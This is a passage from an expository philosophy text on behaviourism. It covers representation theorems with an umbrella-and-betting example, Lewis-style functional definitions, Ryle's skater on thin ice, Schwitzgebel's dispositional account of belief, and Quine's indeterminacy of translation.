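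But the assumption may be false. Perhaps Anna needs cash for a taxi when it is wet and has little use for it when it is dry, so money is worth 16 times as much to her in the rain. She will then accept a bet whenever 0.2 × 16 × (gain if it rains) is greater than 0.8 × (loss if it does not), which means whenever four times the gain exceeds the loss. Ben accepts whenever 0.8 × (gain) is greater than 0.2 × (loss), which is the same condition. They now take exactly the same bets on rain, although Ben expects rain and Anna does not.

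| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Loss from getting wet | 10 | 2 |
| Expected loss without an umbrella | 2 | 1.6 |
| Carries an umbrella that costs 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Most they would pay for a ticket worth 1 in rain, if money is worth the same in all weathers | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Most they would pay for it, if money is worth 16 times as much to Anna in rain | 0.80 | 0.80 |

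Their choices still differ elsewhere. Anna would put up with a heavier umbrella than Ben would, since she would accept a nuisance of up to 2 and he would accept only 1.6. We can remove this difference too by making everything that happens in the rain matter four times as much to Anna as to Ben, and everything that happens in dry weather a quarter as much. Her loss from getting wet is then 8, and her expected loss is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, the same as Ben's. The nuisance of the umbrella is 4 in the rain and 0.25 in dry weather, so her expected nuisance is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1, also the same as Ben's. This second Anna matches Ben in every choice whose results depend on the weather, because such choices depend only on probability multiplied by value, and her probability for rain is a quarter of his while the values she attaches to wet weather are four times as large.

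If we can rule out cases like the second Anna, a person's whole pattern of choices may fix her beliefs and desires together, even though no single choice fixes either and no single belief can be translated into behavioural terms. The umbrella gives one condition on two unknown quantities, and the bet gives another. We can solve for both at once without circularity, just as we can solve two equations for x and y.

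### What Ramsey and Savage proved

Two well-known theorems make this idea exact. The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey sketched the first in "Truth and Probability", which he wrote in 1926, and the statistician Leonard Savage proved the second in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Both are representation theorems. They state conditions on a person's preferences under which we can describe her as if she gave each possible state of the world a probability P and each result a value, or utility, u, and always preferred the option with the higher expected utility. In Savage's version an option f yields a result f(s) in each state s, and its expected utility is

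EU(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s))

where the sum runs over all the states.

Ramsey avoided the circle by finding one degree of belief that he could measure before he knew how strong anyone's desires were. He began with something that the person does not care about for its own sake, such as how a coin lands. Suppose she prefers a holiday to a book. If she does not mind whether she gets the holiday on heads and the book on tails or the other way round, she must think heads and tails equally likely. Ramsey could then use the coin to measure her desires. If she is indifferent between a bicycle for certain and a toss that yields the holiday or the book, the bicycle's value to her is halfway between the other two. Further tosses produce a scale of values, which Ramsey could use to measure her other beliefs. If she is indifferent between something worth 8 for certain and a gamble that yields 10 if it rains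 and 0 if it does not, her degree of belief in rain is 0.8.

Savage's conditions are more explicit. The person must be able to rank any two options, and her ranking must be transitive, so that if she prefers f to g and g to h, she also prefers f to h. If two options have the same result when it rains, her preference between them must depend only on their results when it is dry. Savage called this the sure-thing principle. Her ranking of the results must be the same in every state. The size of the prize must not affect which of two events she would rather bet on, and she must prefer some results to others. Finally, it must be possible to divide the states as finely as one likes, for instance by adding long runs of coin tosses. If she meets all these conditions (and a technical one for options with infinitely many results), exactly one probability function fits her preferences. Her utilities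 are fixed except for the choice of a zero and a unit, which also differ between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

These are severe demands. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people break the sure-thing principle, and no probabilities and utilities of the required kind fit their choices exactly. Davidson compares attributing attitudes to measuring length. We can assign lengths to objects only if "longer than" is transitive. If three rods seem to violate this, we may question transitivity, our test for which rod is longer, or the assumption that the rods are rigid. Similarly, if someone seems to prefer f to g, g to h and h to f, she may be irrational, she may have changed her mind halfway through, or she may not have seen the options as we described them.

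Uniqueness also depends on the formula's assumption that the value of a result does not vary with the weather. Ben satisfies this assumption and the second Anna does not. But she has exactly the same preferences as Ben, so she also satisfies all of Savage's conditions. Applied to her, the theorem yields a probability of 0.8 for rain, although her actual probability is 0.2. She meets Savage's requirement to rank results the same way in all weathers because she prefers more money to less whether or not it rains, even though how much she cares about the money depends on the weather.

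A behaviourist can reply that Anna and Ben are not full behavioural duplicates, because they would react differently to new information. If both became convinced that the toss of a fair coin would decide the weather, Ben would pay up to 0.50 for the ticket that pays 1 in rain, and Anna would pay up to about 0.94. This seems a good reply, and it shows why dispositions matter more to the behaviourist than any record of actual choices. But "became convinced" is another mental proviso. In physical terms, we can say only that somebody makes certain sounds about a coin. To go on matching Ben, Anna would have to react to those sounds by giving rain a probability of 1 in 17. It is doubtful that anyone who understood the announcement could react like that, but to rule it out we would have to assume that she is reasonable, and we cannot learn that from a list of her movements.

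The theorems are also limited as a defence of behaviourism because they begin with preferences. Savage's options are courses of action with results attached, and a person's preferences among them depend on which results she thinks they have. When Anna hands over a coin and takes a ticket, she accepts a bet on rain only if she understands the offer. She may think it is a raffle, as Jones thought the station was a bus terminal. When their conditions hold, the theorems show how to get from preferences to beliefs and desires, but not how to get from bodily movements to preferences. That step needs all of Davidson's provisos again.

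### Defining all the mental states at once

The other repair also began with Ramsey, who had a method for removing theoretical terms from a scientific theory. We replace each such term with a variable and say that there are things related to one another, and to what we can observe, in the ways the theory describes. The result is called a Ramsey sentence. David Lewis developed the method into a general way of defining terms in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) and applied it to mental terms in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972).

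We can try it on the umbrella. Suppose our theory is that people who see dark clouds tend to believe that it will rain, and that people who believe this and want to stay dry tend to take umbrellas. Replace "believes" with B and "wants" with D. Now the theory claims that there are two relations, B and D, such that people who see dark clouds tend to stand in B to rain, and people who stand in B to rain and in D to staying dry tend to take umbrellas. Neither of the mental words is left. Let A stand for a fuller theory of this sort, and O₁ and O₂ for the behavioural terms in it. Bealer writes the resulting definition of belief as follows:

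x believes y if and only if ∃B ∃D [A(B, D, O₁, O₂) & B(x, y)]

The symbol ∃ means "there is". In words, to believe something is to stand to it in the first of two relations that fit the theory. The definition of desire is the same except that it ends with D(x, y). Belief and desire appear in each other's definitions only as "some relation that does such and such", so the definitions are not circular. Lewis, in a passage that Bealer quotes, claims this as an advantage over behaviourism, which can let mental terms define one another only if it can later eliminate the mutual references by putting the terms in some order of priority.

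Schlosser gives a small example for pain. Let x₁ be the pain, x₂ a desire to relieve it and x₃ a belief about how to do so. The functional role of pain, or FRP, is:

FRP(x₁, x₂, x₃): x₁ tends to be caused by damage to the body, x₁ tends to cause wincing and moaning, and x₁ tends to cause x₂ and x₃.

The definition is then:

S is in pain if and only if ∃x₁ ∃x₂ ∃x₃ (FRP(x₁, x₂, x₃) & S is in x₁)

This is too short to be a real definition. Nothing in it connects x₂ and x₃ with behaviour, so a raised pulse and a flushed face would fit it as well as a desire and a belief. A real one would need to include much more of what people know about pain, desire and belief, but it would have the same form.

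Philosophers have generally thought that functionalists can use this method and behaviourists cannot, because the variables stand for states inside the person. Schlosser disagrees. He proposes that x₁, x₂ and x₃ stand for the causal bases of behavioural dispositions, the internal properties that produce the behaviour. Causal bases can interfere with one another. A tired man is disposed to fall asleep, but if he has drunk too much coffee, its internal effects may keep him awake. Similarly, the basis of a desire to keep quiet might stop the basis of a pain from producing a moan. Schlosser suggests that others missed this solution because they understood dispositions as facts about what the whole person would do, which leaves nothing inside the person to interact.

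### Is this still behaviourism?

Schlosser thinks behaviourism can survive the failure to translate mental terms into behavioural terms. On his account, behaviourists and functionalists can both refer to inner states, but they disagree about whether those states are representations, meaning items in the head that carry content. Functionalists accept representations, while behaviourists attribute beliefs and desires only to the whole person, in virtue of her dispositions. Schlosser then rejects behaviourism because it does without representations. He argues that a woman may intend to move to another town before she has any idea how to do it, when no particular behaviour yet corresponds to her intention. He also asks what silent speech could be on a behaviourist view. It happens at a particular time, so it is not itself a disposition, and it is not overt behaviour that displays one. The first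 objection seems weaker, since the woman is presumably disposed to say that she is going to move and to look twice at advertisements for flats elsewhere. Someone silently rehearsing a telephone number may also be disposed to say so if asked, but the rehearsing does not seem to be the same as being ready to report it.

A more direct test of whether the proposal is behaviourist is to apply the definition to two creatures with all the same behavioural dispositions. In the first, damage to the body produces a single inner state, which causes both the wincing and the two further states that make the creature look for relief. In the second, damage acts on three separate sensors, one of which leads to the wincing while the other two lead to the two further states. The mechanisms are matched so closely that the creatures are alike from the outside in every circumstance. Only the first creature fits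 the definition, because no single state in the second has all the effects the definition requires. If the definition is right, then, the first is in pain and the second is not, so supervenient behaviourism is false. The behaviourist cannot reply that a surgeon could reveal the difference by cutting one of the connections, since Byrne had good reason not to count reactions to probes in the brain as behavioural dispositions.

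On this definition, the Newcomers in Byrne's story could still be in pain if their inner states were connected in the same pattern as ours, even if those states were made of different stuff. But a behaviourist holds that the pattern does not matter either.

A behaviourist might try to avoid this result by being less strict about what counts as an inner state. If x₁ can be a condition of the whole body, however scattered, then perhaps some condition of the second creature would fit the definition, and so would some condition of anything that behaves as we do. This would protect supervenience, but the variables would no longer pick out distinct states that can interfere with one another, and Schlosser needed such states to distinguish a hidden pain from no pain. Requiring distinct states makes the definition less behaviourist, because it then depends more on real inner causes.

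For these reasons it seems better to call the view functionalism, which defines a mental state by its causal role and need not mention representations. Bealer argues that functional definitions of mental terms exist if and only if ordinary explicit ones do, so functionalists cannot consistently offer the first and deny the second. But Schlosser's definition is not the translation behaviourists were looking for, even though it contains no mental words. It refers to inner states and what they cause, whereas analytical behaviourism requires a translation into the vocabulary of physical behaviour alone.

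Lewis welcomed this consequence. If "pain" means the state that plays a certain causal role, and physiologists discover that a certain neural state plays that role in human beings, then pain in human beings is that neural state. We do not have to assume the identity on the grounds that it makes the theory simpler. On this view, behaviour helps specify which state we mean, but the state itself is in the nervous system.

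## The skater on thin ice: Ryle's dispositions

Unlike Hempel and Lewis, Ryle (1949) did not aim in *The Concept of Mind* to say what mental words mean without using any. He thought people already knew a great deal about minds. He compared them to villagers who know their way around the parish but could not draw a map of it, and he set out to draw the map. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* gives the usual view, that he argued for analytical behaviourism as a replacement for Descartes's theory of a separate, non-physical mind. Ryle expected readers to call the book behaviourist and thought the label harmless. *Ryle and Behaviorism* (2012) reports that Julia Tanney, a Ryle scholar, denies that he was a behaviourist of any sort.

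### What the skater does

*The Concept of Mind* describes a man who believes the ice is dangerously thin. He skates warily and warns other skaters. He tells himself and others that the ice is thin, agrees with people who say so, objects when someone denies it, and draws conclusions from it. He also shudders and dwells on possible disasters. For Ryle, to believe that the ice is thin is to be prone to do these things and have certain feelings.

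Nearly every item on the list contains a mental word or assumes something about the man's mind.

| What the skater is prone to do | What the description takes for granted |
|---|---|
| Skate warily | He is taking care because of something he thinks may happen |
| Warn other skaters | He means his words as a warning and thinks the others are in danger |
| Object when someone says the ice is safe | He understands the remark and disagrees with it |
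| Dwell on possible disasters | He imagines them, which he can do without moving |
| Shudder | He shudders at the thought of the ice, not from the cold |

Ryle did not try to remove these assumptions. He remarked that the descriptions of the shudders, the warnings and the skating would all include the phrase "thin ice", and that this holds them together. The shared phrase is a serious obstacle for anyone trying to translate the belief into behavioural terms. A film might show the skater slowing down and bending his knees, but a man with a bad ankle might move in the same way. To describe the movements as wary skating on thin ice, we have to mention what the skater thinks about the ice, which is the belief we wanted to define.

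Ryle openly acknowledged the role of desire, which Geach later used against him. He wrote that someone who *knows* the ice is thin will act in the same ways if he "also cares whether it is thin or thick". Ryle left "cares" in place, though anyone translating mental terms into behavioural ones would have to replace it with something about behaviour.

### Dispositions without a complete list

Some dispositions show themselves in only one way. A brittle glass shatters when struck, and a pipe-smoker fills, lights and draws on a pipe. Ryle called these single-track dispositions and thought philosophers had relied on them too much. Hardness shows itself in many ways. A hard object resists pressure, gives out a sharp sound when struck, hurts anyone who bumps into it and makes a ball bounce off it. Ryle thought we would need an infinite series of "if ... then" statements to spell out all we mean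 by calling an animal gregarious. Jane Austen had to show Elizabeth Bennet acting, speaking, thinking and feeling in many different situations to convey her particular kind of pride, because she could not define it by any one thing that Elizabeth always did.

Belief is a disposition of this open-ended kind. Ryle thought philosophers had overlooked this and supposed that a man who believes the earth is round must from time to time perform a special inner act of judging that it is. He compared them to someone who knows that being a solicitor is a profession and concludes that solicitors must perform a unique activity of "solicitoring". Since people only see solicitors drafting wills, defending clients and witnessing signatures, this person infers that they must do their solicitoring behind locked doors.

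So a translation of "he believes the ice is thin" into behavioural terms would never be complete, and most of the items in it would still need translating. Neither fact troubled Ryle. "Knows French" is also vague, but no less useful for it. We say that a man knows French even if he doesn't reply sensibly when he is drunk, asleep or in a panic.

### Tickets and universities

Ryle compared a statement about a disposition to a season ticket. If we know that John Doe knows French, and learn that he has read a telegram in French, we may infer that he understood it. The statement that he knows French permits this inference, as a ticket permits travel, but it does not describe anything happening inside him. Similarly, if we know that the skater thinks the ice is thin, we may expect him to call his children away from the middle of the pond, and we can explain why he does so.

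To decide whether a soldier hit the bull's-eye by skill or by luck, we look at his other shots, how he adjusts when the wind rises, and the advice he gives his neighbour. This evidence goes beyond the single shot, but Ryle denied that we are using it to guess at a hidden event behind the shot.

A person who looks for such an event makes what Ryle called a category mistake, treating something as belonging to one logical type when it belongs to another. A visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the University is. He expects another institution, but the University is the way the ones he has seen are organised. On Ryle's view, someone who has seen how the skater acts and talks and then asks to be shown the skater's belief makes the same mistake. In *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes a man who wonders what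 containers a bank uses to keep its cash apart from its "anti-cash", although a bank statement does not describe containers. Dennett thinks Ryle's kind of behaviourism is plainly true of bank balances but allows that it is controversial as a theory of the mind.

Geach exploited a weakness in the comparison with tickets. When rubber begins to lose its elasticity, something happens to the rubber. Geach joked that, on Ryle's account, it would seem that an inference-ticket is about to expire. Place thinks Geach was right, and also accepts Brian Medlin's more general charge that Ryle often confused questions about concepts with questions about what exists. This matters a good deal for behaviourism, because even if Ryle was right that we use "he believes the ice is thin" as a licence to predict and explain, the man may still have something inside him that makes the predictions come true, and the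 belief may be that thing, as Lewis thought.

### Intelligent action or bodily movement

Ryle evidently gave up on translating mental terms into physical ones, if he ever wanted to. Whether he kept the other half of behaviourism, the claim that mental facts are facts about behaviour, depends on what "behaviour" means.

"Behaviour" may mean intelligent action, such as warning, objecting and taking care. The claim that beliefs are dispositions to behave is then plausible, since a belief that made no difference to anything a person would do, say or think would hardly seem to be a belief. But it explains mental facts by other mental facts. Ryle's notion of what people do is wider still and includes what they do silently. He held that a man who argues a case in his head exercises the same skills as one who argues it aloud, and that the difference matters only for practical purposes, such as whether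 an examiner can give him marks. Two people might therefore be alike in everything an onlooker could observe and yet differ in behaviour, in Ryle's sense, because only one of them was silently composing a limerick.

If "behaviour" means movements and sounds, the claim is a real reduction. Ryle gave no reason to believe it, and he seems to have rejected it. He said that if the early behaviourists thought thinking "just consists in making certain complex noises and movements", they were wrong. He also wrote that a man who gabbles need not differ physically from one who talks sense. He compared them to a bird that is flying south and a bird that is migrating, whose wings may be moving in exactly the same way. Saying that a bird is migrating adds something about where it will go on flying. A behaviourist about movements could accept this, and say that the gabbler and the sensible talker would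 make different sounds later if someone questioned them. But Ryle never claimed that such further differences are all differences in sounds and movements.

Ryle's argument against hidden mental events does not support the reduction either. When a railway signal moves, we can infer that someone has pulled a lever in the signal-box, because people have been inside signal-boxes and seen how they work. If minds were as Descartes described them, nobody could observe another person's mind, so nobody could have learned which inner events go with which movements. Yet people understand one another every day, so Ryle concluded that this understanding cannot be an inference of that kind. This is a good argument against a theory on which other minds cannot be inspected. But surgeons can open a skull, and physiologists can find out which brain states go with which actions, so the argument leaves open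 the possibility that beliefs are brain states. It also doesn't show that two people with the same dispositions to move must believe the same things.

### Two defences

Stout openly defends a non-reductive behaviourism. He presents it as a way to understand talk of minds, not to get rid of it, and he thinks it should leave room for free will and consciousness. He suggests that being in pain could consist in a readiness to writhe, groan and so on whenever this is "both appropriate and possible". Nobody could tell from a physical description alone when groaning is appropriate, because that depends on such things as whether the person has a reason to keep quiet. This would be a problem for someone trying to translate mental terms into behavioural ones, but Stout's behaviourism doesn't require a translation.

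Stout still thinks his view rules out a creature that behaves and is disposed to behave just as we do but has no conscious mind. He discusses *The Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace human beings and imitate them. The aliens, he says, are pretending, and pretending requires a mind. They also behave like us only in our company, and the rest of the time they tend their pods and plan to kill everyone. A pretence has to be part of some way of behaving that is not pretence, so if the aliens never stopped imitating us, they would be living a human way of life.

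This is a good reply to the suspicion that someone different might be hiding behind a perfect imitation, but it doesn't deal with a creature that makes all our movements with nobody behind them. If behaving as we do means telling jokes and falling in love, hardly anyone will deny that the creature has a mind. But if it only means making the same movements and sounds, many people think the creature could still lack a mind, and Stout needs an argument to deny this. He says his opponents beg the question by assuming such creatures are possible, which seems fair. But he also admits, about a similar imaginary case, that behaviourists must provide a convincing account of the mind before they can show that the case makes no sense.

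Place reads Ryle as a behaviourist about language. People use words mainly to tell one another about things they can both observe, and children learn the words when someone shows them examples. So ordinary mental words must primarily describe and explain what other people say and do. Place thinks this holds for most mental words but not all. Ryle himself admitted some private events, such as tingles, tunes in the head and silent sums, although Place thinks the admission embarrassed him.

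Place makes a stronger factual claim about beliefs and desires than Ryle did. Ryle denied that dispositions are causes. Place replies that if the glass had been less brittle, the stone would not have broken it, so its brittleness was one of the causes. He considers a disposition a real, present state of its owner, distinct from the structure that underlies it. An engine's horsepower, for example, results from how the engine is built but is not identical with its parts. Two engines of different design can have the same horsepower, and on this view two skaters with very different brains could presumably have the same belief. This comes much closer than anything in Ryle to an ontological behaviourism about belief that does without translation. But an engineer can measure horsepower without using a mental word, and nobody has shown how to measure wariness that way. Place also restricted the view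 to states such as belief, knowledge and desire, and thought sensations and mental images were brain processes.

### Beer in the fridge

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, developed Ryle's account into a theory of what belief is. His example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. People associate this belief with a cluster of dispositions, which he calls a dispositional stereotype, and to have the belief is to match the cluster well enough. He sorts the dispositions into three kinds:

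- behavioural, such as saying that there is beer in the fridge, or going there when one wants a beer
- phenomenal, meaning dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprise if the beer has gone
- cognitive, such as concluding that there is beer in the house

No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for a belief. Tigers typically have stripes and four legs, but a white tiger or a three-legged one is still a tiger. Likewise, Joe may believe there is beer in his fridge but be too stingy to offer a thirsty guest any. Schwitzgebel counts this as an excusable exception, since Joe will behave like anyone else who knows where his beer is once the guest has gone. If Joe denied having beer without such a reason, we would expect him to depart from the pattern in other ways too. Schwitzgebel doubts that any rule can separate the excusable exceptions from the others, and he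 says that nobody could complete the list of dispositions without circularity. These admissions would defeat an attempt to translate belief into behavioural terms, which Schwitzgebel is not attempting.

Ryle's list already included imaginings and feelings, but Schwitzgebel departs from behaviourism by adding that the dispositions to have experiences are *irreducibly* phenomenal. Suppose two people open their fridges and find the beer gone. Both say "Oh" and look behind the milk, but only one of them feels surprised, and no question or test would ever reveal the difference. Although they are behavioural duplicates, only one has all the dispositions that go with the belief. On Schwitzgebel's account they can therefore differ in how fully they believe that there was beer in the fridge, which supervenient behaviourism rules out. A behaviourist could answer that the case is impossible because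 feeling surprised is itself only a disposition to behave, but that claim about experience needs its own defence.

### When there is no yes or no

Joe knows that his fridge is full of Budweiser, but he does not think Budweiser is a kind of beer. If a guest asks for a Budweiser he will fetch one, and if she asks for a beer he will apologise. Does he believe that there is beer in the fridge? Schwitzgebel answers that Joe has part of the pattern, and that neither yes nor no is quite accurate. *In Between* (2001) calls this an in-between state of belief and argues that such states are common. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes a more serious case, in which a person sincerely says that all races are intellectually equal but is disposed to act as if his own were superior.

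*The Concept of Mind* also describes such a skater. He insists, to himself as well as to others, that the ice will hold, but he keeps to the edge, calls his children away from the middle and keeps an eye on the life-belts. Ryle concluded that the man has qualms. Schwitzgebel's account suggests that he has some of the dispositions of a person who believes the ice is safe and some of the dispositions of a person who believes it is not.

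The skater talks about the ice without any hesitation but skates on it with great caution, and no single degree of confidence seems to fit both. Someone who thought it 60 per cent likely that the ice would hold should hesitate when he talks about it as well as when he skates on it.

Other philosophers think that believing something means having a mental representation of it. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, explains that Schwitzgebel calls such accounts deep, because they identify a belief with whatever causes the pattern, and calls his own superficial, because it identifies the belief with the pattern itself. On a deep account, whether the skater believes the ice is safe might have a definite answer that nobody has yet discovered, whereas on Schwitzgebel's there is nothing left to discover once we know everything the skater would do, think and feel. In-between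 cases fit Schwitzgebel's view well but do not prove it, because the skater might have two conflicting representations, one guiding his speech and the other his feet, and the result would look the same.

Schwitzgebel lets whoever describes the man judge how close a match is close enough in the circumstances. For example, a friend deciding whether to follow him on to the ice should pay more attention to where he skates than to what he says.

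## An untranslated language: Quine and Davidson on irreducible mental talk

Ryle described his skater with words such as "warn" and "agree", which assume that we already understand what the man says. Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, asked how much an observer could find out without that understanding. He imagined a linguist translating the language of a people no outsider has met, with no interpreter and no related language. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess.

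To test the guess, the linguist asks "Gavagai?" in various situations and notes whether the speaker agrees. But first he has to work out which sounds express agreement. Suppose people usually answer "Evet" or "Yok". He can repeat their remarks back to them, and if they mostly reply "Evet", that is probably their word for yes.

Quine wanted to describe the results of these tests without using mental words. Chisholm had pointed out that people say "rabbit" when they believe a rabbit is there, whether or not one is, so an account of the word that mentions rabbits will soon have to mention belief too. Quine therefore referred to stimulations, such as patterns of light falling on the eye, which a good imitation rabbit could also produce. A stimulation belongs to the affirmative *stimulus meaning* of "Gavagai" if it would change a speaker's answer to "Gavagai?" from no to yes, and to the negative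 stimulus meaning if it would change the answer from yes to no. Both are facts about what the speaker is disposed to do.

"Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have the same, or nearly the same, stimulus meaning. This looks like the kind of behavioural translation that earlier philosophers wanted, and Quine was willing to apply it to some beliefs. Leaving aside liars and animals, he thought "He believes there is a rabbit there" could plausibly mean that the believer would, if asked, assent to some sentence that has the same stimulus meaning for him as "There's a rabbit" has for us. But the method works well only for sentences that people accept or reject because of what they have just seen or heard, so it helps much less with a belief about reincarnation.

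### Rabbits and stages of rabbits

Even with rabbits, the tests leave open whether the speaker's word "gavagai" applies to rabbits, to brief stages in their lives, or to their attached parts. The same stimulations would prompt him to say yes in each case. Pointing does not help, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a stage of a rabbit and to a part of one.

The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but only after translating the local expression for "is the same as", which he can do in more than one way. Two manuals of translation might deal with the answers as follows.

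| Situation | Question and answer | First manual | Second manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rabbit, seen in the morning and again at noon | Same gavagai? Yes | It is the same rabbit | They are stages of the same rabbit |
| Two rabbits, seen one after the other | Same gavagai? No | They are different rabbits | They are stages of different rabbits |
| One rabbit sitting in the grass | How many gavagais? One | There is one rabbit | There are stages of one rabbit |

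The second manual makes up for its odd translation of "gavagai" with equally odd translations of the words for sameness and number. A linguist would naturally prefer the first manual, assuming that people tend to have short words for whole animals and longer expressions for their stages. Quine did not object to this as a working rule, but he denied that it was a law about how people speak.

Quine's general thesis, the indeterminacy of translation, is that two translation manuals can both fit everything a language's speakers are disposed to say, including their answers to questions nobody will ever ask, and still translate countless sentences incompatibly. Two translations of one sentence might even differ in truth value, provided no stimulation would lead anyone to assent to either.

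The rabbit example does not establish this much, since the two translations are true in the same circumstances in every row of the table. Quine admitted that he could not give a real pair of rival manuals, because somebody would have to translate a whole language a second time from scratch. He argued instead from the linguist's methods. Few sentences are tied closely to stimulation, and translating the rest depends on guesses about individual words and constructions. This makes the thesis plausible for abstract subjects such as religion, where translation depends most on those guesses. But he wrote that there "can be no doubt" about it, which seems too confident for a claim without a worked example.

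### No fact about which manual is right

Scientists sometimes face a choice between theories that no evidence could settle. For instance, two theories might attribute different geometries to space and compensate with different accounts of how bodies shrink and stretch as they move. Quine thought that one such theory could still be true and the other false. But he said of the two manuals that there is not even "an objective matter to be right or wrong about".

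A. W. Moore explains the contrast in *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*. For Quine, all facts are physical facts. The two theories of space disagree about the physical facts, whereas the two manuals agree about all of them, including every sound speakers make or are disposed to make. Moore adds that there are still some facts about what "gavagai" applies to. If the speakers had used the word only when it rained, neither manual would have been acceptable. But there is no fact about whether the word applies to rabbits *as opposed to* whatever an equally good manual assigns to it.

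Quine first stated the indeterminacy of translation as the claim that two men could be exactly alike in their dispositions to speak and yet mean very different things by the same words. Two such men would be a counterexample to supervenient behaviourism, at least for meaning. But Quine immediately noted the obvious protest that a difference in meaning which no disposition reflects is no difference at all, and he restated the thesis as one about translation manuals. On the restated version the two men do not differ in meaning, because any manual that fits one of them fits the other. The thesis is therefore compatible with supervenient behaviourism about meaning, since behavioural duplicates share whatever facts about meaning there are, though there are fewer of these facts than people suppose.

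An opponent can ask why dispositions to speak should include all the relevant facts. Quine thought it would be inappropriate to look inside the speaker's head even if we could, because the linguist is interested in a shared social practice and not in one person's nerves. Verhaegh reports that Quine believed children can learn a language only by observing what other people say and being corrected by them, and that he concluded a linguist must be a behaviourist. This describes a learner's evidence well, but it is less clearly a reason to think that what she learns has no features beyond that evidence. Two children could come to use "rabbit" in exactly the same way through different mechanisms.

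Quine considered a similar objection, that the nervous system of someone fluent in both languages pairs each sentence with its correct translation. He granted that it pairs them somehow, but replied that another fluent speaker's nervous system might pair them differently, even if the two spoke each language in exactly the same way and differed only in how they translated. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because an opponent could say that these two people mean different things and that the difference lies in their nerves. If neuroscientists found a mechanism that tracks whole animals over time, and none that represents momentary stages, most people would take this as a reason to prefer the first manual. Quine could reply that linking such a mechanism to the meaning of a word is just one more choice by the translator. Whether that reply is convincing depends on how much more natural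 one choice is than the others.

### The double standard

The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano revived the medieval term "intentional" for mental states that are about something, as a belief may be about rabbits. Chisholm developed Brentano's work into the claim that nobody can explain words like "believes" and "means" without using other words of the same family. Quine agreed in section 45 of *Word and Object*.

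He thought that indeterminacy accounts for this. If a linguist may use the word "believes", he can say that "gavagai" means "rabbit" if and only if speakers are disposed to apply it to all and only the things they *believe* to be rabbits. This rule would select the first manual, but the linguist can't tell whether speakers believe they are looking at a rabbit or at a stage of one until he has translated what they say. *The intentionality of observation* (1973) describes the result: on Quine's view, even all possible evidence would not determine whether two people believed, desired or meant the same thing.

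Quine also thought that reports of belief lack a fixed standard of accuracy. When we quote someone's exact words, we record a sound much as we might record a bird call. When we report in our own words what he said or believes, we imagine ourselves in his state of mind and say what would then come naturally to us, which Quine called an essentially dramatic act. We do the same for a mouse when we say it wants to get back to its hole. How far a report may depart from the original depends on why we are making it.

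Quine concluded from the irreducibility of intentional talk that it has no basis and that a science of it would be empty. One could instead conclude that psychology needs an independent science of the intentional. Quine didn't propose that people stop talking about beliefs, and he thought they couldn't manage if they did. He recommended keeping words like "believes" for everyday purposes and for sorting out many logical puzzles, but mentioning only the physical constitution and behaviour of organisms when describing "the true and ultimate structure of reality".

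Quine is probably the clearest case of someone who gives up the behaviourist claim about words but keeps something close to the behaviourist claim about facts. He holds that talk of belief can't be translated into behavioural terms, and that there are no further facts for it to describe. But his strict inventory of facts includes the physical constitution of organisms as well as their behaviour, so it would not satisfy a behaviourist who thinks what is inside the Newcomers doesn't matter.

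### What irreducibility shows

Brentano's side could use the same premise to argue that beliefs are real and more than behavioural. If no description of behaviour captures what we report when we say that someone believes in life on Mars, and such reports are sometimes true, then we are reporting something more than behaviour. Roderick Girle complains in *Three Contrasts in Quine on Modality* (2010) that Quine rejects the good along with the bad. A coherent theory of belief might make sense of the everyday uses that Quine found confusing, and one could accept it without accepting all of Brentano's views.

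But irreducibility does not establish either conclusion. In *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959), J. J. C. Smart defended the view that sensations are brain processes. He pointed out that we may not be able to translate statements about nations into statements about citizens, even though a nation is nothing over and above its citizens. So the failure to translate talk of belief does not show that beliefs are anything extra. The example seems to count equally against Quine, since nobody concludes that talk of nations has no basis.

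To decide between Quine and Brentano, we would need to know whether anything besides behaviour favours one attribution of belief over its rivals. Facts about the brain might, and so might facts about how a person's words are causally connected with things around her. If they did, there would be facts about belief that go beyond behaviour, though those facts might still be physical. Introspection does not settle much. Many people would say they know from their own case that they are thinking about rabbits and not about stages of rabbits, but the sentence "I am thinking about rabbits" is as open to a second translation as any other.

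We often correctly predict what people will do from what they believe, which suggests that attributions of belief track something. But this success can't show that one of the two manuals is uniquely correct, because both would lead to the same predictions.

### Mental states as diseases

Verhaegh's study of Quine's 1980 Immanuel Kant Lectures shows that Quine was more moderate than Section 45 can suggest, and did not dismiss everything he could not state in behavioural terms. On Verhaegh's definitions, Quine fully accepts neither logical nor ontological behaviourism. In the lectures he called it "excessively restrictive" to admit only mental states for which we have full behavioural criteria. Elsewhere in 1980 he compared mental terms with "electron spin", which no observation defines but which physicists accept because it makes their theory as a whole simpler and more coherent.

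Quine also explained how words that people learn from behaviour can come to apply where there is none. Someone sees my worried face, or the danger I am in, and calls my state anxiety. After another lesson or two, I apply the word to later states that feel similar, even when I show no outward sign. Behaviour lets us teach the word and check that people are using it properly, but it doesn't follow that the word stands for the behaviour.

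Quine compared mental states to diseases, as Hilary Putnam had done earlier in arguing against behaviourism. A doctor can diagnose a disease from its symptoms, including those that only the patient can report, before anyone knows which germ causes it. The disease is not the set of symptoms. Sometimes there is no disease behind the symptoms. Doctors once diagnosed "the vapours", but the cases had no single cause. Quine expected some supposed mental states to turn out like this. He said in an interview that behaviour manifests mental states but does not constitute them, and that neurology would provide the full explanation of both.

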